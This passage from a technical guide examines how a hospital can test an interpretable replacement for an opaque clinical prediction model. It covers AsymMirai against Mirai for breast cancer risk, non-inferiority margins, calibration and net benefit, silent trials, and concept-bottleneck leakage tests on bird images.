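The screen shows a heat map of the asymmetry and a red box around the location with the highest score. A radiologist can see, for instance, that the box is on a breast implant or that the woman was badly positioned, and discount the prediction. However, the image network that produces the features is still opaque. The radiologist can see where the two breasts differ most according to the model, but not which property of the tissue made the difference large.

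The researchers tested both models on 41,988 examinations of 16,314 women in EMBED, a collection of mammograms from Emory University in Georgia. The number of women with enough follow-up fell for the later years, to 5,419 at five years.

| Years ahead | AsymMirai AUC | Mirai AUC | Difference | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.84 | −0.05 | .002 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.74 | −0.05 | < .001 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.72 | −0.04 | < .001 |
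| 4 | 0.67 | 0.72 | −0.05 | < .001 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.71 | −0.05 | < .001 |

### Whether a loss of 0.05 is "similar performance"

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that AsymMirai "performed similarly" to Mirai, but their p-values show that it was significantly worse at all five horizons. A significantly worse model can still be similar enough, as in the example with 5,000 cases, but judging that requires a margin, which the researchers didn't set.

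The published results include a confidence interval for each model but not for the difference between them, which a non-inferiority test needs. That interval can be approximated from the reported figures. At one year, the difference is −0.05 with a p-value of .002, which corresponds to about 3.1 standard errors. The standard error is therefore about 0.016, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.08 to −0.02. At five years, the p-value is below .001, which implies an interval no wider than that. Because these intervals are reconstructed from rounded numbers, their ends could be off by 0.01 or 0.02.

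On these figures, AsymMirai would have passed a non-inferiority test at one year only with a margin of more than about 0.08. With a margin of 0.05, the result would have been inconclusive. At one year, Mirai ranked 16 out of 100 pairs of women in the wrong order, and AsymMirai ranked 21 in the wrong order. At five years, the numbers were 29 and 34. *Researchers Develop Deep Learning Model to Predict Breast Cancer*, an announcement from RSNA, which publishes *Radiology*, says that AsymMirai performed "almost as well" as Mirai, which is a fairer description because it indicates some loss of accuracy.

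How much the loss matters depends partly on how much better Mirai is than the alternatives. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*, a review, describes a comparison by Arasu and colleagues in which Mirai had a five-year AUC of 0.67 and Tyrer-Cuzick, a traditional model that uses family history and other personal risk factors, had 0.61. A loss of 0.05 would cancel most of that advantage. But The ASCO Post reports that Mirai's five-year AUC was at least 0.75 at all seven sites of an earlier validation, and that Tyrer-Cuzick's was 0.62 at one of them, Massachusetts General Hospital. A loss of 0.05 there would cancel less than half of Mirai's advantage. A hospital would need results from all three models on its own patients to set a sensible margin.

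Donnelly and colleagues support "similar" by noting that the two models' confidence intervals overlap at every horizon. At one year, AsymMirai's runs from 0.73 to 0.85 and Mirai's from 0.79 to 0.89. This overlap is a poor guide to the difference between the models. Each interval is wide mainly because few women developed cancer within a year, so the AUC depends heavily on which of them were in the sample. Both models scored the same women, so most of this uncertainty cancels out when one AUC is subtracted from the other. If the models had been tested on separate groups, the interval for the difference would have run from about −0.13 to +0.03. The paired interval is less than half as wide and excludes zero.

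### Home advantage and repeated examinations

AsymMirai was trained on other patients from the same Emory collection used to test both models, while Mirai was trained on data from elsewhere. Only AsymMirai could therefore adapt to Emory's machines and patients. As a result, the comparison may understate how much accuracy a hospital would lose by switching from Mirai to AsymMirai, unless the hospital retrained AsymMirai on its own data.

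The results in the table also come from Emory's validation group, patients whose data developers normally use to choose a model's settings. The researchers used this group because the earlier outside test of Mirai had used it too. They then tested AsymMirai again on a separate test group and got similar results, which makes serious overfitting unlikely.

The women had an average of 2.6 examinations each. DeLong's test treats all examinations as independent, but two mammograms of the same woman look alike, and a model that ranks one wrongly will often rank the other wrongly too. The paper describes no correction for this, so its confidence intervals are probably too narrow. If each woman's examinations were exact duplicates, the one-year interval would widen to roughly −0.10 to 0.00. The actual widening at one year is probably much smaller, because most women with cancer would have had only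 one examination in the year before diagnosis. The five-year results are more vulnerable to this problem, since one woman may contribute several examinations before a single cancer.

A simple remedy is to resample patients instead of examinations. The developer draws women at random with replacement, includes all the examinations of each woman drawn, and calculates the difference between the two AUCs. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. *Mammo-FM* (Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a later mammography study, used this kind of patient-level resampling. The UK study with the 5-point margin had a related problem because each radiologist had read many of the scans, so it used a version of McNemar's test that allows for such clusters.

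Results on the same collection also depend on which examinations researchers include. Removing diagnostic mammograms, which doctors order when they already suspect a problem, lowered Mirai's five-year AUC from 0.76 to 0.71. *Longitudinal Risk Prediction in Mammography with Privileged History Distillation* (2026) reports AUCs for Mirai on EMBED of 0.768 at five years and 0.806 at one year. If a developer took AsymMirai's AUC from one paper and Mirai's from another, the gap could therefore partly reflect differences in the examinations or time periods used.

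### Subgroups and the AUC of 0.92

The researchers also compared the models within racial groups. Among African American women, AsymMirai's one-year AUC was 0.73 and Mirai's was 0.82, a loss of 0.09. Among white women, the AUCs were 0.84 and 0.89, a loss of 0.05. At five years, the losses were 0.07 and 0.04. The loss was larger in the group for which Mirai was already less accurate, although the samples are too small to establish that the losses differ. Part of the problem is probably the image network that both models use. African American patients supplied less than 4% of Mirai's training data but 42% of the EMBED data.

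The one-year loss among white women wasn't significant (p = .07), but it was the same size as the significant loss among all women. The smaller group gave a less precise estimate. For women under 50, the researchers describe the two models' performance as similar. The one-year difference in this group was −0.04 (p = .16), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.10 to +0.02. These data are compatible with a loss twice as large as the overall one.

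The paper reports a three-year AUC of 0.92 for women in whom AsymMirai highlighted nearly the same place at successive examinations. If this held up, the explanation would show radiologists which predictions deserve more trust, which a risk score alone can't do.

However, the result comes from a small, selected group. Of about 10,000 women with repeated screening, 549 had a red box that moved by no more than 40% of its width, and 183 of those had enough follow-up for the three-year figure. Only five of the 549 developed cancer, so the AUC depends on how the model ranked the examinations of at most five women. The researchers also tried several cut-offs for this movement and highlighted 40% because performance was high there, which tends to exaggerate the result.

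The figure also doesn't show that AsymMirai beats Mirai. Mirai has no red box, so the researchers looked instead for women whose Mirai scores were stable over time, and this didn't reliably identify better predictions. That is a different group of women, so a fair comparison would give both models' AUCs for the same 183 women. Until someone repeats the analysis with a cut-off fixed in advance and many more cancers, the 0.92 is promising but should play no part in a non-inferiority decision.

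### Tests at other hospitals

Two later studies ran AsymMirai on patients from other hospitals, and both suggest a larger gap than at Emory. *VMRA-MaR* (Sun, Thrun and Kampffmeyer, 2025) used Swedish data from Karolinska University Hospital.

| Years ahead | AsymMirai AUC | Mirai AUC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.92 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.84 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
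| 4 | 0.67 | 0.79 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.77 | −0.13 |

AsymMirai's AUCs are close to its AUCs at Emory, while Mirai's are 0.06 to 0.10 higher than at Emory. In the third of women with the densest breast tissue, which makes tumours harder to see, the one-year AUC was 0.70 for AsymMirai and 0.87 for Mirai.

There are reasons to be cautious about this comparison. Sun and colleagues were presenting their own new model, so AsymMirai was only one of several baselines. They don't say whether they retrained it. They also report a C-index, an overall measure of how well a model orders women by time to cancer, of 0.81 for AsymMirai and 0.82 for Mirai. Such close values are hard to reconcile with AUCs that differ by 0.12 or more.

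The other study, by Ghosh and colleagues, tested Mirai and AsymMirai on patients in Boston. The researchers also built new versions of both, replacing the image network with one they had trained on 821,326 mammograms and the accompanying reports. The new AsymMirai's AUC was about 26% to 36% higher than the original's, but still lower than the new Mirai's. They report AUCs of 0.87 for the original Mirai and 0.85 for the new one. These figures imply that the original AsymMirai scored below about 0.68, nearly 0.2 lower than the original Mirai.

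The Boston result also suggests that much of the accuracy AsymMirai lost outside Emory was due to its image features rather than its comparison of left with right. If so, a developer could recover accuracy and keep the readable left-right comparison. But the new versions had an advantage this time, because the researchers trained them to match Mirai's predictions on other Boston patients.

Mirai's own accuracy also varies a great deal. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* found a C-index of only 0.63 among Mexican women, and 0.55 on one make of mammography machine. In settings like these, a modified model that passed a strict non-inferiority test against Mirai might still be too inaccurate to use. The hospital therefore also needs a minimum accuracy that doesn't depend on Mirai's.

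### How small permitted losses add up

A modified model that passes its test usually becomes the reference for the next update. Suppose the hospital's margin is 2 points and each update loses 0.8 points of accuracy from the previous version. Each update can pass, but after four the model is 3.2 points less accurate than the original. Statisticians call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it was tested against.

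Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated how a model can become less accurate over a series of updates. They mention that a well-meaning company might submit worse versions while trying, for example, to make a model simpler or more interpretable. In their simulation, an update had to be within 5 points of its reference on both sensitivity and specificity, and better on at least one. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. Although each update looked like a reasonable trade, two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

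| Each update compared with | Updates approved, on average | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 0 | 0.788 | 0.787 |
| Latest approved version only | 8.9 | 0.715 | 0.719 |
| Original version only | 1.2 | 0.779 | 0.778 |
| Every version approved so far | 1.0 | 0.778 | 0.781 |

Comparing each update only with the original fails once a model has improved, although it seems to be enough here. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while, then alternately got worse and better. When the researchers compared updates only with the original, later versions could lose most of the improvement and still pass, and the final sensitivity and specificity were both about 0.75. Comparing each update with every approved version kept both at 0.80.

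The stricter rule delays approval of good updates. When every proposed version was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole run was 0.75 under the stricter rule and 0.77 when updates had to match only the latest version. A hospital that changes its model once a year could easily accept this delay. A company that follows a change plan authorised by the FDA may update far more often, so delays would matter more, but small losses in performance would also have more chances to accumulate.

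Feng and colleagues tested each update on newly collected patient data. If the hospital used the same 5,000 cases every year, its developers would gradually learn which changes did well on those cases, and the test would become easier to pass even if the model didn't improve.

The strict rule also depends on patients staying much the same, because its guarantees hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout (*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, 2020). In a simulation where the ranking of the models kept changing, the rule approved versions that looked better only temporarily, and sensitivity ended at 0.63, compared with 0.77 for the original model. The hospital should therefore keep the original opaque model and every version it has approved in working order, and score all of them on recent patients whenever it considers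 an update.

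## Checking what a single accuracy figure hides

A modified model whose AUC stays within its margin can still give patients the wrong probabilities or fail at another hospital. The hospital should check for such faults before it replaces the opaque model, and decide in advance which results would stop the release.

### Plotting and repairing calibration

A concept bottleneck model trained on few images may be overconfident, while a heavily constrained additive model may make predictions too close to the average.

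A calibration plot shows such errors. The developer sorts the test patients by predicted risk, divides them into groups, and plots the share of each group who had the event against the group's average prediction. For a well-calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. The following invented results are for a modified model and five groups of 1,000 patients.

| Predicted risk | Events predicted | Events observed |
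|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 27 |
| 3% | 30 | 57 |
| 8% | 80 | 111 |
| 20% | 200 | 208 |
| 48% | 480 | 397 |
| Total | 800 | 800 |

The totals match, but the model understates low risks and overstates the highest ones. If the ward gives extra monitoring to everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more, the third group does not receive it, although 11% of those patients deteriorate.

The shape of such a plot depends partly on where the developer divides the groups, so Van Calster and colleagues recommend also drawing a smoothed curve with confidence intervals. They advise against relying on a significance test of calibration, which can miss serious errors in a small study and flag trivial ones in a very large one.

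The usual repair is logistic recalibration. The developer fits

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the original prediction and p′ the corrected one. A model that needs no correction has a = 0 and b = 1. A value of b below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. In the table, a is about −0.37 and b about 0.7, which turns 48% into 40% and 8% into 11%. The correction doesn't affect the AUC. When Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, women had 23% more cancers than it predicted. Its b was 0.93, so the spread was about right, and recalibration brought its curve closer to the diagonal.

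Logistic recalibration also preserves an additive model's explanation. The developer multiplies every curve by 0.7 and adjusts the constant, and the points on the doctor's screen still add up to the prediction. Isotonic regression, a popular alternative that fits a rising step function to the data, doesn't preserve this sum. It can also assign a probability of exactly zero, which makes the log loss infinite if the event then happens, as *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) points out.

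Recalibration doesn't always help. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) found in nearly 2,000 experiments that smooth corrections did better than methods that sort predictions into bins. But *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) tested five methods on 21 kinds of model, and Platt scaling, which closely resembles logistic recalibration, improved log loss only about half the time. EBM and CatBoost seldom benefited from any of the methods. This may be partly because the researchers had to hold back some training data to fit the correction.

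The hospital should recalibrate the model only if the plot shows a fault. It should do so with patients who appear in neither the training data nor the final test, and give the reference model the same treatment so that the comparison is fair. Van Calster and colleagues cite a minimum of 100 to 200 events for assessing one model, and say that comparing two often takes more. If the corrected curve is still clearly off near the 10% threshold in new patients, the hospital shouldn't release the model.

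### Net benefit at the decision threshold

Calibration matters most where it changes what happens to a patient. By monitoring everyone with a risk of 10% or more, the ward accepts up to nine unnecessary interventions for each patient who needs one. It thus treats a false positive as one ninth as bad as a missed case. Net benefit applies this weight to the model's results:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t),

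where n is the number of patients and t is the threshold.

Suppose that among 1,000 patients the reference model produces 80 true positives and 200 false positives. Its net benefit is 0.080 − 0.200 / 9, or 0.0578. The modified model produces 76 true positives and 190 false positives, for a net benefit of 0.0549. It misses four more patients, and its ten fewer false positives offset only 1.1 of those misses, so the net loss is equivalent to about 2.9 true positives per 1,000 patients.

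The modified model is still 0.6 percentage points more accurate, because it makes four more errors of one kind but ten fewer of the other. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, which hardly any doctor would do. The same problem arose with ADNEX, where recalibration raised sensitivity but lowered accuracy.

The hospital can judge whether 2.9 is a large loss by comparing it with the reference model's advantage over using no model. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX found 414 of the 434 cancers among 894 women and gave 164 false positives, a net benefit of 0.443. Giving every woman advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.428. The model's advantage was therefore about 14 true positives per 1,000 women, and a loss of 2.9 would remove a fifth of it.

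The threshold is a medical judgement, and clinicians from several countries suggested values from 5% to 40% for ADNEX. Developers therefore plot net benefit over the whole plausible range, as a decision curve. At a threshold of 30%, each false positive would count for 3/7 of a true positive, and the modified model would have a slightly higher net benefit if both models' counts stayed the same.

Poor calibration also lowers net benefit, so recalibration should come first. For the 5,000 patients in the table, it moves the third group above the threshold and gains 2.4 true positives per 1,000 patients, nearly as much as the loss in the example.

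*Beyond AUC*, a review of prediction models in cancer care, argues that a model with a high AUC but poor calibration and no net benefit isn't ready for use. A replacement has to meet a stricter standard because the hospital already has a working model. The release should stop if the replacement's net benefit, at thresholds the ward's doctors would use, is lower than the reference model's by more than a margin fixed in advance.

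### Predictions that were right and become wrong

Two models can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. Suppose that each classifies 90% of 10,000 patients correctly and that they disagree on 8%. Because their accuracies are equal, the modified model corrects 400 of the reference model's errors and misjudges 400 patients whom the reference model classified correctly. The two accuracies alone would be consistent with any number of new errors from 0 to 1,000. AsymMirai's scores, for instance, had a correlation of only about 0.70 with Mirai's, so the two often ranked the same women differently.

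Researchers who study software updates call these cases negative flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that even a confident, correct prediction can flip after a slight shift in the boundary between classes. *RAGFlip* (2026) cites evidence of the same problem in search systems, where average results can improve while individual queries get worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no universal warning sign of flips in language models. The hospital therefore has to count flips on patients whose outcomes it knows. It should also state the denominator, since 400 flips are 4% of all patients but 4.4% of the 9,000 whom the reference model judged correctly.

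Some predictions usually flip even when a developer retrains the same opaque network from a different random starting point. The number of these flips is a fair baseline for the modified model.

Developers can reduce flips by training the new model partly on the old one's predictions. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), earlier researchers framed this as a constraint that keeps the flip rate at zero or below a set limit. But the new model may also learn the old one's mistakes. Others keep both models running and choose between their predictions case by case. That would defeat the hospital's purpose, because the opaque model would still decide some cases.

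A flip count also leaves out what doctors have learned about the old model's errors. Suppose they have noticed that it overstates risk for dialysis patients, and they routinely discount its warnings. If the modified model estimates these patients' risk correctly, doctors who keep discounting its warnings will dismiss correct ones. The hospital should tell them which known errors have been fixed and which new ones have appeared.

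A limit on the total number of flips isn't enough, because some flips do far more harm than others. Doctors should read the newly missed cases. If these include patients any doctor would have recognised as emergencies, or if many share a condition, the hospital should hold the model back even when the total is low.

### Subgroups with too few cases

The modified model's design suggests where its new errors may occur. An additive model will give inaccurate predictions for patients whose risk depends on a combination it can't represent, and a concept bottleneck will do so for patients with a sign that isn't among its concepts. An overall calibration plot can hide these errors. If a model predicts 10% for everyone, and the true risk is 15% for a fifth of patients and 8.75% for the rest, the plot will show perfect calibration. Van Calster and colleagues suggest a separate plot for each important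 group.

A model can look safe in a small group only because the group contains few cases. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. They reported a sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup where they could calculate it, and took this as support for the model's safety. For girls it was 100%, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%, but the girls' data included only six scans of obstructed kidneys. When all six of six cases are detected, an exact interval is 54% to 100%. For infants with swelling on both sides, the 100% came from a single scan. Resampling the data, a common way to calculate such intervals, can't measure the uncertainty here, because if the original data contain no misses, neither will any resample.

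A proper subgroup test needs many patients, because all 251 deteriorating patients required for a 5-point margin must come from the subgroup. If the subgroup makes up a tenth of the ward and 5% of its members deteriorate, the hospital would need about 50,000 ward patients. With only 60 deteriorating patients from the subgroup, it could rule out a loss of about 10 points but nothing smaller.

Testing many groups can produce false alarms. Among 20 groups with no real difference, a test at the 5% level will flag one on average. The hospital should name a few groups in advance, chosen because the design or past experience suggests a risk, and pool data with other hospitals where it can. A clear loss beyond the margin in any of these groups should stop the release. If the result for a group is inconclusive, the hospital needs more cases from that group before using the model on it.

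### Later patients and other hospitals

A model can perform well at one hospital by learning patterns specific to that hospital. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which the accuracy of pneumonia-detection models varied between hospitals. The study also found evidence that the models could exploit hospital-specific information. Testing a model on later patients checks whether it stays accurate as treatment and record-keeping change, and testing it at other hospitals checks whether it depends on local patterns.

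One successful outside test is weak evidence. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) used six groups of real patients to show that a model may succeed simply because the outside patients have a similar spread of risk to the training patients. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) recommends checking how performance changes as patients become less like the training data. If performance falls sharply, the hospital would need a way to identify unfamiliar patients and avoid using the model on them.

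The hospital should score both models on the same patients at every site. If both do worse at a new site, the patients there are probably harder to predict or the data are poorer. If only the modified model does worse by more than the margin, the likely cause is the explanation mechanism or its training, and the hospital shouldn't release the model at that site.

### Whether readable models cope better with change

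A simpler model may hold up better on cases unlike its training data, since it has less room to learn local quirks. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), using an additive model built from smooth curves and pairs of features. They cut a connected region out of each data set, trained on everything outside it and tested on the cases inside. A search algorithm picked regions that were especially hard to predict from the remaining data. They measured how much lower R², the share of variation in the outcome that a model explains, was than in an ordinary test.

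R² fell less for the additive model than for LightGBM on 18 of 22 data sets. The additive model's average advantage was 0.25, but two data sets accounted for over 60% of the total, and the median was about 0.12. A smaller fall also doesn't guarantee better predictions, because a model that starts with a lower R² can fall less and still end up with a lower one.

The result may not hold in a hospital. All the data sets had numerical features and outcomes, and the relation between features and outcome stayed the same, but that relation may shift when a hospital changes its treatment. The winning model also used every possible pair of features, which for 30 features means 435 heat maps, far more than a doctor could read. EBM's step-shaped curves may also predict less well than smooth curves across gaps in the data.

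Other evidence is more limited. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) found that an interpretable model of emotion in music lost less accuracy than opaque ones when researchers altered the inputs to mislead the models. However, opaque models trained on such inputs did about as well, and hospitals rarely face these attacks. Billa and colleagues changed the mix of outcomes between training and testing. Among readable models for predicting quantities, EBM stayed near the top of the rankings, while decision trees and polynomial regression slipped. The study didn't test any opaque models.

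AsymMirai seemed to show the opposite pattern, with its gap to Mirai widening outside Emory. Together, these results suggest that smooth additive models have a modest advantage on unfamiliar combinations of familiar measurements. That advantage doesn't justify skipping tests at other sites, or accepting a larger loss of accuracy at the original site in the hope of robustness elsewhere.

### Running the modified model silently

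A model that passes tests on stored data can still fail when connected to the hospital's live systems. In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the new model receives each patient's data as it arrives, but doctors don't see its predictions.

The kidney model that Kwong and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.90 on stored images. In its first silent trial, from August to December 2020, the AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. The researchers noticed that the new patients were younger and more often had obstructions on the right side, but giving the model age and side raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, because the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. After the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model on both sets of data, and its AUC was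 0.91 in a second silent trial on new patients.

That second trial was essential because the researchers had used the first to find the repair. The hospital should likewise start a new silent period after any change to the model or its inputs.

A silent trial can measure more than accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends also recording missing data, delays, and how often the model meets patients it wasn't built for. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run covering 1,052 admissions. It gives results for each month, which can show a gradual decline that a single total would hide. A ward with 400 deteriorating patients a year would need three to six months to reach the minimum of 100 to 200 events. A bank could make the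 same comparison during the routine model monitoring that US guidance covers.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 studies but no formal guidelines for hospitals planning these trials. Nearly all the studies reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the predictions against what clinicians found in the patients. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that an international project is developing guidance.

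Running two models side by side biases the comparison, because the reference model still influences care. Suppose only the reference model flags 20 patients who would deteriorate without extra monitoring, and the monitoring prevents this in ten of them. Those ten then appear in the records as false alarms for the reference model and correct predictions for the modified one. Doctors should therefore review the cases on which the models disagree and judge whether each patient needed the intervention, without knowing which model flagged them.

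The hospital should stop the release if the modified model falls outside any of its earlier limits during the silent run, or if missing inputs often prevent it from making a prediction. Even a good silent run doesn't test what happens when doctors act on the new predictions. If a model predicts that certain patients are unlikely to survive and doctors withhold treatment as a result, more of those patients will die and the predictions will look correct. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can harm patients in this way while its AUC and calibration remain good after release.

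## Testing whether predictions depend on the explanation shown

A modified model can pass every test of accuracy even if the reasons it shows the doctor have little to do with its predictions. Additive models are easy to check, because anyone can add up the displayed points and compare the total with the prediction. Concept bottlenecks, which predict from scores for named features, are harder to check because a neural network produces the scores. These may also add up to the prediction, but the score labelled "fluid around the lung" may reflect something other than fluid.

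### Leakage and poor grounding

Leakage can be invisible to the person reading the scores. In the earlier example of 200 patients, half have an air pocket, which isn't on the model's list of concepts. If all 200 also have a clouded patch in the lung, the network could learn during joint training to give a patch score of 0.92 when there is an air pocket and 0.88 when there isn't. A doctor would take both scores to mean that there is almost certainly a patch. But the second part of the model can use the difference to distinguish the two groups, which raises the model's accuracy on these patients from 55% to 85%.

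In a concept embedding model, the information can also go around the scores, through the unnamed coordinates of each concept's vector.

A concept score is poorly grounded when it responds to the wrong evidence. If the sickest patients have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, the network could learn to raise the fluid score for any image from that machine. The score might still be right most of the time, and the prediction might depend only on the displayed scores. But a doctor who sees no fluid and sets the score to 0 would also remove the model's main sign that the patient is very ill.

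### Predicting the outcome from the true concepts

In the simplest test, the developer trains a classifier on the correct concept labels alone and compares its accuracy on held-out cases with the concept model's. If the concept model is much more accurate, it may be using information that the concepts don't contain.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, applied this test and several others to models that identify birds. CUB is a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for features such as a curved beak. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept bottlenecks and found that 72 used CUB.

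The classifiers received 112 yes-or-no labels for each photograph, recorded by its annotator. The best classifier, a small neural network, named the right species 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Widely used concept models exceed 70%, so the annotations alone don't explain their accuracy.

Saralajew and colleagues treat 37% as the middle of a "reference band", not as a ceiling, because a model could exceed it without leaking. Only one person annotated each photograph, and some labels are wrong, such as a tail colour for a bird whose tail is out of view. A model could identify more birds by detecting the concepts more reliably than the annotators did. An image model can also pick up how curved a beak is, while the label records only whether it is curved. The standard training set has only about 24 photographs per species, so the classifier may not have learned to use all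 the information in the labels. The researchers give no exact width for the band and place results as far apart as 25% and 43% inside it. The test can therefore justify a closer look at a model that scores 70%, but it can't prove that the model leaks.

The training labels are also a problem. Most developers take a majority vote of the photograph annotations within each species and give every photograph of that species the same concept labels. A bird with hidden legs is still labelled with a leg colour, and a female is labelled with the male's plumage if most of the photographs show males. These class-level labels match the annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Agreement is just 84% even where annotators were most certain, so careless annotation explains little of the mismatch.

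A network that reported only what each photograph shows would thus agree with the class-level labels about 82% of the time, or somewhat more often where the annotator was wrong and the majority right. Concept models reach about 95%, so they must often report features that aren't visible, presumably by recognising the species and then listing its usual features. Because each species has a unique list, a model that recognised every species could score 100% on the concepts without examining the features themselves. Very high concept accuracy on such labels is therefore a warning that the model may be inferring features from the species.

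A hospital would create the same problem if it saved radiologists' time by copying concept labels from diagnoses, so that every scan from a pneumonia patient was labeled as showing a clouded patch. It should have radiologists label what they see on each scan, and have two of them independently label the same sample of scans to measure how noisy the labels are.

Artificial data avoid the noise. Skirzyński and colleagues generate pictures of robots from nine body parts, and the developer sets the rule that assigns each robot to one of two types. Knowing the rule, the developer can calculate the best accuracy achievable from any subset of the concepts, and a model that consistently exceeds it must be leaking. This test can expose a design that tends to leak, though the design may behave differently on X-rays.

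### Rebuilding predictions from the displayed scores

The next test checks whether the model uses information that isn't in the concept scores it displays. The developer runs the finished model on many images, saves the scores, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the outcome from them. If the model is clearly more accurate than the probe, its predictions may depend on something the screen doesn't show. The developer then repeats the test with every score rounded to yes or no. Any further loss of accuracy shows how much information the rounding removed.

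Saralajew and colleagues did this for a concept embedding model and a standard concept bottleneck.

| Model | Training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding | class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Concept embedding | per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Standard bottleneck | class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
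| Standard bottleneck | per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |

With per-photograph labels, the concept embedding model was about 15 points more accurate than the probe trained on its scores. To check whether the probe was simply too weak, the researchers trained another one on the model's internal vectors, and it reached 68.6%, slightly more than the model itself. The missing information was therefore in the vectors, where a user can't see it. Rounding the scores lowered the first probe's accuracy by another 13 points, to close to the 37.5% that the true concepts support.

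The gaps for the standard bottleneck are smaller, at 1 to 4 points, and harder to interpret. This model computes the species only from its scores, so the gaps may arise because the probe was trained separately. But a model with a small gap may still have leaked information in its scores. With per-photograph labels, even the standard bottleneck's rounded scores identified 52% of the birds, well above what the true concepts supported.

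### How the extra information gets into the scores

To find out where that information comes from, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the image could affect each concept score. They trained networks to predict only the class-level concept labels, froze the scores, and used a probe to measure how well the scores identified the species. They compared a standard network, which can use most or all of the image for every score, with networks that compute each score from a single square patch. The largest patch is 33 pixels wide and covers about 2% of the 224-pixel-wide image.

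| Area behind each concept score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With the largest patches, the accuracy achievable when predicting species from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. The researchers conclude that most of the species information in the standard network's scores came from outside any one patch. A network that sees the whole image can raise the "curved beak" score because of the wings, the background or the bird's general shape.

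Part of the 29-point fall is probably less of a concern, because concept accuracy fell too. A small patch can't show the shape of a wing or a pattern that runs across it. Switching to patches also meant switching to a different network, and the researchers say their results don't show exactly how much each cause contributed. The similarity between 43% and 37.5% means little, because the 37.5% comes from per-photograph labels, while this network learned class-level labels, which would identify every species if it predicted them perfectly. When the researchers trained the same design on per-photograph labels, its scores supported only 25% accuracy.

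Joint training, in which the patch network also learned to predict the species, made the network's scores more useful for identifying birds but less accurate as descriptions of them. Species could be predicted from the scores with 55% accuracy, up from 43%, but concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%. A hospital worried about leakage can avoid this by training the two parts separately.

### Hiding the relevant part of the image

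An occlusion test checks whether a concept's score is grounded, meaning that it depends on the part of the image where a person would look for the concept. The developer blurs that part in images that show the concept and records how far the score falls. Blurring can also change the score simply because blurred images look unlike the network's training data, so the developer separately blurs a random area and an unrelated part for comparison. A well-grounded score should fall much more when the relevant part is blurred.

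In the concept embedding model, blurring the relevant part of the bird lowered the concept score by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Blurring a random area lowered it by 0.017. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. The model used that part to predict the species, but the concept scores barely changed when it was blurred.

The 33-pixel patch network responded more strongly. Blurring the relevant part lowered its scores, which run from −1 to 1, by an average of 0.437, while blurring a random area lowered them by 0.082. The effect was much larger for the head than for other parts of the body. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, but blurring other parts lowered the scores of their own concepts by only 0.135.

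The locations of the patches explain why. The highest-scoring patch was close to the head for 80% of head concepts, but close to the body for only 18% of body concepts. The network often used the head as evidence for the colour of the belly or wings, because the head is a good indicator of the species and the species determined every label. When Saralajew and colleagues trained the same network on per-photograph labels, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. Better labels therefore improved the grounding considerably, though the highest-scoring patches for tail and leg concepts were still rarely in the right place.

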